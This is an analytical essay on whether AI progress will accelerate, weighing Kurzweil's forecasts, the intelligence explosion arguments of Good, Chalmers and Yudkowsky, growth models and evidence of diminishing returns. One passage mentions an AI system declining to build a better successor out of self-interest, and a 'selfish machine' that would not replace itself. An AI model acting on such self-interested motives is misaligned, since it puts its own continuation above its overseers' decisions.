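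Moravec's first case also shows that a steady exponential trend does not prove that computers are improving themselves, because people working at a constant pace could have produced it. Kurzweil's equations have no term for people, although people did nearly all the design work in the decades his chart covers. If people still limit the pace of improvement, the curve is weak evidence of what will happen once they no longer do.

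The equations for resources fit the history poorly. They make the doubling time inversely proportional to spending, so cutting it from three years to one would take only three times as much money. Yet Kurzweil reports in the same essay that the money invested in high-technology companies going public had grown more than a thousandfold in 25 years. This is not the same as all spending on computation, but if that spending had grown as much, the model implies that the doubling time would have dropped from three years to about a day. Extra money must have bought much less extra progress than the model assumes, as believers in diminishing returns would expect.

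### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil blames most bad forecasts on what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that progress will continue at its present speed. One of his examples is the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the existing speed, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. If the speed of a project doubles every year, it completes nearly 33,000 times its first year's work in fifteen years.

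He made his most famous forecast by applying this reasoning to technology as a whole. The rate of progress doubles every decade, he wrote, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The figure is easy to reconstruct. Let the first decade run at twice the starting rate, the next at four times and so on, until the tenth runs at 1,024 times:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

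The same steps explain his claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. But this method applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the full century contains about 14,800 years of progress, the first 25 years contain 67, and 100 years of progress take 30 years.

Kurzweil also gave inconsistent estimates of past progress. In 2001 he wrote that the twentieth century's progress was equal to 25 years of progress at the then-current rate, but by 2003 he had lowered this to 20 years. If the rate of progress had doubled smoothly every decade, the figure would be 14 years.

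These differences matter less than the unit, a "year of progress", which nobody has defined. The total depends almost entirely on the definition. Suppose computing power doubles every year for a century. If progress is measured in doublings, the century contains 100 years of progress at today's rate, with no acceleration. If it is measured by the calculations per second that each year adds, the century contains about 10^30 years of progress. Kurzweil's own formula for computing, which includes the second exponential, gives only about 200 years when progress is measured in doublings, a hundredth of his claim.

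Kurzweil gets the doubling per decade from the "paradigm shift rate", which he illustrates with the time major technologies need to spread. But this time cannot keep shortening for long. If a technology took five years to spread in 2001 and the time halves every decade, it will take less than two days in 2101. People would have to hear of a new technology, obtain it and learn to use it within those two days, before the next one arrived. Kurzweil agrees that people without enhanced brains could not live at that pace, and he expects them to merge with their machines.

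The starting point has also moved from 2001 to 2020, because Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, reissued the 20,000-year passage for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near* without changing the phrase "today's rate". If the rate had doubled every decade since 2001, it would have been almost four times as high by 2020, and the same century would contain only a little over 5,000 years of progress at the 2020 rate.

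### What 2029 and 2045 stand for

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In a 2024 interview, Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, he recalled that experts at a Stanford conference had expected it to take a hundred years. He still held to 2029 but admitted that the test is not very well defined and that some people thought a machine had already passed it. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a more demanding version of the forecast, that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do", which would include physical tasks the Turing test does not measure, such as repairing a roof.

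Experts once thought the forecast far too optimistic, but it now falls within a year or so of the date Hassabis gives for AGI. In 2001, Kurzweil thought the most promising route to AI was to scan the human brain and copy its design. But he also predicted that computers would be able to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Today's systems are much closer to the second idea than the first.

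Kurzweil predicts the singularity itself for 2045. In 2001 he had said only that it would come shortly before the middle of the century. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) derives the exact year from the price of computing. He estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, about as many as all human brains perform together. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

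Kurzweil chose 2045 because the quantity will be enormous by then, and nothing special happens to the curve in that year. An exponential curve has no "knee", the point where growth seems to explode, although he writes of one in the essay. A quantity that doubles every decade seems to take off around year 70 when plotted over 100 years, but around year 170 when plotted over 200.

Kurzweil now predicts a smaller gain. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to add millions of times the computing power of their own brains by connecting them to the cloud, and Porsche quotes him as promising a million times. His earlier figure, a billion times all human intelligence, is a billion times per person if divided equally, so the two are roughly comparable, and the newer one is about a thousand times smaller. At one doubling a year, the difference is ten years of growth, yet the date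 has stayed the same. In his 2001 talk he spoke of a million times as many connections in the brain, and in the essay of the same year he promised memories a trillion times as large. The law of accelerating returns does not imply any particular one of these figures.

### What $1,000 of computing buys

One of the essay's checkable forecasts is that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023. Kurzweil estimated that capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

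Kurzweil's own figures fall short of his forecast for how much computing power $1,000 would buy. In the Bessemer interview, he said that the leading computer in his data, a Google machine, performed 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about 150 times less than he had forecast. The newsletter *Halfway to the Singularity* also found a shortfall of two orders of magnitude in his data, and noted that his 2024 book avoids numerical predictions.

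For the years from 2000 on, Kurzweil counted the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. If the figure for 2023 counted conventional calculations, his forecast would have been nearly right. But Google designs these chips for neural networks, so their price should already include much of that saving.

The newest data also fall short of Kurzweil's fitted formula, which gives about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026. Epoch AI's best figure is 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, for another Google chip. A bit-operation is a smaller unit than a calculation, but even if each counts as a full calculation, $1,000 buys about one-thirtieth of what the formula predicts.

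Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (uncertainty range 36% to 66%). At 49%, it doubles about every 21 months, whereas under Kurzweil's formula it should by now double in less than 11 months. The table starts from Kurzweil's figure for 2023 and assumes growth continues at 49%.

| Computing power | Price | Kurzweil's date (2001) | Date at 49% a year |
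|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 | 2036 |
| One human brain | 1 cent | 2037 | about 2065 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 | 2093 |
| All human brains | 1 cent | 2059 | 2122 |

The last dates are not reliable forecasts, since no one knows whether a trend of a few years will last a century. But they show how much the original timetable depended on the second exponential. Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly mattered, because even a thousandfold underestimate would delay his dates by only nine years. With growth of 49% a year, the delay would be 17 years.

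Kurzweil seems to have given up the second exponential. In 2001 he stressed that his logarithmic chart of computing power curved upwards, whereas plain exponential growth would give a straight line. In 2024 he called the chart "an absolute straight line". His new figures run from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 130 billion in 2023. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or growth of about 56% a year. Epoch AI's 49% is close to that long-run average. The trend is remarkably durable, but it shows no sign that the growth rate is still rising.

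*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends the older, steeper curve. It adds a graphics card from 2023 to Kurzweil's chart, finds it still on the trend, and suggests that recent doubling times of two to three years reflect only the flattening of one S-curve. By 2030, computing will be about ten times cheaper if growth is exponential and about a thousand times cheaper if the steeper curve returns. Growth of 49% a year would bring a sixteenfold improvement in seven years. A new kind of hardware could still speed this up, but it would have to do so very soon.

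Hardware prices are only part of the cost of intelligence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running frontier models to reach a given score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms and economic forces contributed, along with better chips. Kurzweil always wanted to count every layer of innovation, and by this measure progress is far faster than his hardware curve. This helps explain how his date for human-level AI can look reasonable although his hardware forecast failed. But the price fell for a fixed score, and much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best available performance has not become cheaper at the same rate.

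His forecasts did worse outside computing. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. In 2024 he put the annual gain at about four months and moved his date for a full-year gain to 2029. He also predicted that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about once a decade. If US growth had started at the 3.5% a year that he described as the Federal Reserve's speed limit, it would now be about 20% a year, twice the rate that Clark's forecast implies.

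### The charts of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers consists mainly of lists of milestones. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards the present.

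Critics such as the biologist P. Z. Myers object that the line reflects the choice of events. People know more about the recent past and find it more important. A list may include both the telephone and the computer, less than a century apart, but treat a hundred thousand years of stone tools as a single event.

A slight bias of this kind is enough to produce the line. If someone picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is 90% of the time between the earlier event and the present. The points then lie on a perfect straight line, regardless of what happened in history. A scholar in 1500 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, leading to 1500.

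Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists by other people, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points formed a thicker band, because the lists disagreed about dates and which events mattered, but the trend was the same. This answers the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory, but it does not remove a bias that all the lists may share, since their compilers all looked back from the modern world.

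The real rate of change must also depart from the straight line at some point before the present. If the gap between milestones shrinks in proportion to the time left before the present, milestones come infinitely fast at the moment the chart is drawn. Kurzweil's own model excludes this kind of hyperbolic growth, and it did not happen in 2005. Some acceleration over the whole of history is still hard to deny, since a person in the Stone Age could expect to see no new technology in a lifetime, but we cannot use the charts to measure how fast it is.

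*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* similarly accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking his examples by leaving out the many technologies that did not follow his law, though one reader answered that the charge is of little use without specific cases. Kurzweil holds that the law applies to all technology, but that one can measure it precisely in information technologies. His strongest evidence comes from that field, where a calculation per second per dollar means much the same in 1950 as in 2023, and nobody has to decide which events were important.

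## The intelligence explosion argument

Kurzweil's law depends on a long series of inventions, each improving the tools for the next, while I. J. Good's argument needs only a machine better than people at designing machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might build it. He thought the main difficulty would be reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby with much more money, and the equivalent of the baby Newton with slightly more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

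Good (1965) stated the intelligence explosion argument in a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and people would never need to invent anything again.

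Good was wrong about when the machine would arrive. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the later paper he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century. But his argument is about what happens after the first such machine is built. He also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted it.

His reasoning establishes the first step. If people build a machine that designs better than they do, that machine can design something better than anything they could have built, including itself. The later steps do not follow, because each improvement might be smaller than the one before.

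### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

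1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers's explosion could be far slower than Vinge's hard takeoff.

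Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

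Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses, and copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is easier to extend, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which favours the premise, although no improvement so far has started from a system that matched people at everything.

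The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, and each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The forty-ninth generation will be superintelligent. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

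Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to matter a great deal among people. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, and an average person would have designed nothing comparable. This is evidence of large returns to intelligence at one point in history, but it does not show whether the next invention will be harder to find. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the argument on this point, calling its growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

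The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence, just as Kurzweil's forecast depends on how one defines a year of progress. Chalmers therefore requires a measure that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming. If people could build a machine that programs better than they do, and if gains in programming ability brought at least proportionate gains in the ability to create better programmers, programming ability would explode, and so would anything that depends on it closely enough.

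This version makes it easier to see where the argument might fail. Chalmers calls anything that would stop the feedback itself a *structural* obstacle. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything above their own level, or returns might diminish, which he considers the most serious of the three. A *correlation* obstacle arises if the feedback works but the ability that grows has little to do with the abilities people care about. For instance, AI systems might become extraordinary programmers without getting much better at making peace.

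Chalmers calls the remaining obstacles *manifestation* obstacles, because they would keep systems from using abilities they have. These could include a war, an energy shortage, a ban, or an AI system's decision that a more intelligent successor would not be in its interests. Good had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. His conclusion is much weaker than Good's "unquestionably", since it allows for people deciding against an explosion.

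### Returns on thinking

Chalmers asks whether increases in intelligence remain proportionate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a problem of investment. An AI system can use its intellectual work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more intellectual work. Yudkowsky asks how much the system gets back for what it puts in, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

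He returns to his comparison with a chain reaction and takes his terms from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In this reactor k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round produces for the next.

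One of the three possibilities Yudkowsky describes for AI is an "intelligence fizzle", which happens if k is below one. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI system that invests an amount of work w might gain only log(w). Using base 10 logarithms, a million units of work would gain 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 units would raise the total gain to about 6.000003, and further rounds would add practically nothing.

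If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what it produces, and AI systems would join it as additional workers. Growth would gradually speed up until the economy doubled within months, but each system would contribute only a small part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, and stresses that such an economic speedup differs from Good's thesis because it doesn't require greater-than-human intelligence.

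If k is well above one, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue for this outcome. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more selection. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could make comparable improvements to itself.

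The point about brains is a good reason not to assume that AI will grow at the pace of human economies. The evolutionary evidence is weaker. Yudkowsky calls his short version incredibly oversimplified, and natural selection does not get better at designing brains with each one it produces. The evidence may show that better brains were not hard to find, but it does not show how much a better brain helps in finding the next one. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

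### The argument as a growth model

Economists now state the problem with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use it as the starting point for their models of AI research:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of AI software. It doubles when developers can train a system to the same ability with half the computing power. *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the rate at which software improves.

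The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is often below 1 because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way or make the same discovery twice. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort speeds up improvement by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.68. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as software gets better. If β is 0.5, each time software doubles, the same effort yields a percentage growth rate about 29% lower.

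As long as people do the research, L does not rise merely because A has risen. With a constant number of researchers and a β above zero, growth slows down. But suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good gives twice the research effort on the same chips. Then L rises in step with A, and if both start at 1, we can replace L with A:

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

This equation has the same form as Moravec's, with 1 + λ − β in place of p. Each time software doubles, the additional effort multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

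The solution, when λ and β differ, is

A = [1 − (λ − β)t]^(−1/(λ−β))

If λ is larger than β, the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite at t = 1/(λ − β). Suppose growth starts at 100% a year, compounded continuously, which would improve software by a factor of about 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, A becomes infinite after 1/0.25 = 4 years. With λ = 0.25 and the same β, A is (1 + t/4)^4, which grows forever but at a falling percentage rate.

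| Year | λ = 0.25, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.5 | 12 | 33 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | no value |

After one year, the three cases are still close together. Passing the threshold need not lead to a sudden change. If λ exceeds β by only 0.05, the growth rate takes ten years to double and 20 years to become infinite.

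No software can become infinitely good, so λ and β must change before the infinite date. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore models the distance to the limits of software, along with the returns to research and the initial speedup from automation. The threshold determines whether growth accelerates, but growth can go only as far as those limits allow. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case and call the weaker condition *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even without additional researchers or chips from outside.

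### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from history without knowing either exponent. If software and research effort have both grown at steady percentage rates, the added effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, the ratio is 2 if software doubled twice while effort doubled once, and 0.5 if effort had to double four times for the same gain.

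In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems do the research. Forethought, the organisation that published the paper, describes these systems as handling the whole cycle from framing research questions to testing new AI systems. Davidson and Houlden's model supports a similar conclusion, but they say in their summary that both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

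Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, which is exactly the threshold in the simple model. They take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they assume that research effort also triples, because the staff of the leading companies and the number of AI chips have each grown by about that much. These figures are too uncertain to show which side of the threshold software research is on. Among the other estimates they list, the efficiency of algorithms grows 2.5-fold a year in the first stage of training at the largest scale, or tenfold when all stages of development count. If research effort triples every year, the ratio is about 0.8 with the lower figure and 2.1 with the higher one.

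They also drop the assumption that software twice as good means twice the research effort. People still do much of the work, so the feedback depends on how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Improving algorithms by about 15% raises the score by one point. With a ratio of 1, the feedback sustains itself only if each one-point gain also raises research effort by at least 15%.

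They roughly calculate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

In Yudkowsky's terms, this means k is a little under 0.6. Such a loop dies out if outside investment stops growing, but while investment continues, software improves more than twice as fast under the same model as it would without the feedback. A company can therefore benefit greatly from using AI in its own research without being close to an intelligence explosion.

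The comparison of 9% with 15% depends on uncertain estimates, though. With the tenfold estimate of software progress, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. If Claude only doubled their productivity, the 9% falls to about 4%, below even the lower threshold. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the returns to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it is weak evidence about whether one will begin next year.

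### Computing power as a limit

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million automated researchers might accomplish little if they have to wait for the same computers.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments contribute equally at first, and AI then multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand while computing power stays the same. In the standard economic formula, research output rises about 270 times if σ is 2, and about 32 times if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output less than doubles, however many researchers there are.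 If σ is zero, experiments need researchers and computing power in a fixed ratio, so the extra researchers add nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using limited data on wages and research computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so computing power need not stop the feedback. The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts σ at about zero, which means that computing power could stop it. The disagreement depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, because clever researchers can save a lot of computing power only if they do.

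Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. In their online summary, they point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so developers could speed up both as software improves. A training run that takes three months today would take three weeks if algorithms were four times as efficient and developers kept the model the same size.

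But progress in algorithms may depend more on computing power than this reply assumes. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much of the past progress in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. In their extreme example, capability is the computing power used for training multiplied by the level of software, but software above the level of computing power adds nothing. With 100 units of computing power, raising software from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to a million leaves capability at 10,000. They also suggest that the pattern may have arisen because companies had more and more chips and therefore looked for algorithms that would make use of them. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms.

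Software progress can also be limited by the parts of AI development that AI can't yet improve. Suppose that training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves. AI progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI systems learned to improve the other process too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, because many observers think the agents find only the easy improvements.

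### Software alone, or chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI systems could improve AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Better software can run on existing computers immediately, but chips with a better design must be manufactured first, and large increases in production need new factories, machines and power stations.

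Yudkowsky's scenario for an explosion begins with the software loop. An AI system improves quickly by rewriting its own programs or getting access to more existing computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". He supposes that by the time these gains run out, the system will be intelligent enough to invent much faster ways of making hardware. In the reactor comparison, software corresponds to the neutrons released at once and factories to the delayed ones.

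A loop through hardware is slower, but it can avoid the shortage of computing power that might stop the software loop. In the fullest model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. Progress could accelerate this way even if algorithms never improved. The loop also works within a single company when better models bring in more revenue and the company spends it on computing power.

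Building more computing capacity also depends on many people outside the laboratory. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Such opposition does not stop a more efficient algorithm from running on existing chips. An intelligence explosion is therefore easier to prevent deliberately, and there is more time to do so, once AI progress depends on new construction.

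A software explosion might still change little else for a while. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but not at the wider range of work that matters to the economy. This is a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. Mathematics and programming might then advance quickly while fields where results are harder to check advanced slowly. Such an explosion would only partly fit Good's description, since his machine surpassed people in every intellectual activity.

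### How the argument differs from Kurzweil's

Kurzweil treats acceleration as a general law that already governed evolution and the history of technology, with AI as its latest product. In the intelligence explosion argument, acceleration comes from a feedback loop in AI research, which may be weak today and strong in ten years. Supporting the argument would require evidence that λ/β is above one and that AI systems can supply the research effort. The argument is therefore less useful than Kurzweil's law for predicting dates, but it is easier to correct, because progress slows in the model if the exponents turn out to be unfavourable.

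Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with their machines. Chalmers agrees that people with enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion, because they might find better ways to enhance themselves. But he suspects a biological core would limit their speed and perhaps their intelligence, so enhancement would be at best a first stage, after which systems without a biological core would do the designing.

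In the growth model, people matter only as part of L, the research effort, and an hour of a person's work counts the same as an equally productive hour of an AI system's work. If some research tasks always require people, those tasks limit the speed of the whole process, even with unlimited computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves this for one such model. If no tasks require people, the feedback can continue without them.

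## The case that returns diminish

In the growth model, each advance makes the next one harder, and AI progress speeds up only if extra research effort more than makes up for this. Sceptics think it usually doesn't. Some argue from the history of science, others from data on research spending and economic growth. A few accept that AI may improve quickly but doubt that the rest of the world will change as fast.

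### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made one of the best-known objections to Kurzweil's date of 2045. Their argument, which they called the *complexity brake*, was that as people study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work. Their main example was the brain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that a closer look at the brain reveals ever more variation between neurons.

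According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of neuroscience, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign of one. Breakthroughs come irregularly, they argued, and some force scientists to reconsider what seemed settled. Duplicating a brain would also require knowing how its parts work together, just as simulating a bird's flight takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy.

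Kurzweil (2011) answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was playing on, since he cited only the essay of 2001. Kurzweil had already used his main argument in 2006 against the writer Kevin Kelly, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. The genome contains the design of the brain, and he estimated that this design takes up only 30 to 100 million bytes. A brain has far too many connections for the genome to list them one by one, and much of the brain's complexity must therefore come from simple rules applied repeatedly.

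This shows that the design is compact, though a compact design can still be hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, but people studied the game for centuries without mastering it.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave a better reply: people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scans, whereas developers succeeded by training AI systems on human writing, but his general point has held up well. The developers did not need the deep theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Allen and Greaves were writing about a singularity, and one can still say that these systems have not started one. But their claim that nobody could write the software without such a theory is much harder to believe than it was in 2011.

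The complexity brake might also slow AI research itself. Developers can build AI without understanding the brain, but they still have to find better algorithms, and each one may be harder to find than the last. Allen and Greaves gave no measurements of how much harder.

### What a doubling costs

Economists have measured this for computer chips and several other technologies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

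growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

One way to calculate research productivity is to divide the growth rate by the "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. The blog Nintil notes that this approach takes for granted that a technology keeps improving at its usual pace, rather than stagnating, and measures how much more research is needed to maintain that pace.

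The density of components on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so each one contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, medical innovations and individual firms. Nintil mentions a follow-up by other economists that extended the result beyond the United States.

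Moore's law continued to hold because the number of researchers rose by about 7% a year, just enough to offset the decline in research productivity. We therefore can't tell from steady exponential growth alone whether ideas are getting harder to find; we also need to know how much research effort sustained that growth.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. If that doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds almost two million times as much density as a researcher in the 1970s did. Whether ideas have become harder to find therefore depends on whether one measures percentage growth or the number of components added. The study measured percentage growth, so The Register went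 too far when it wrote that a researcher's output is 18 times less effective at generating economic value.

Percentages are the right unit for the intelligence explosion argument because the growth model uses them, but for chips the percentages support the argument. Density grew by about 35% a year (compounded continuously) and research effort by about 7%, so the ratio of λ to β is about 5, far above the threshold of 1. With λ at 1, β is about 0.2. The table shows the results under three assumptions about research effort, with density starting at 1.

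| Year | Effort stays constant | Effort grows 7% a year | Effort doubles whenever density doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 14 | 33 | no value |
| 20 | 80 | 1,100 | no value |

The middle column shows the history of Moore's law. In the last column, density becomes infinite after about three and a half years, even though research productivity falls as steeply with each doubling as it did in reality. An eighteenfold fall in productivity does not prevent an explosion if each improvement automatically brings the extra research effort.

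The last column assumes, very generously, that research inputs double along with chip density. Denser chips can run more AI researchers, but chip research also needs factories and physical experiments, which do not double. Chips are also an unusually favourable case. If another technology improves by 1% a year while research effort grows by 4%, the ratio is only 0.25, and automating the research would not make growth accelerate.

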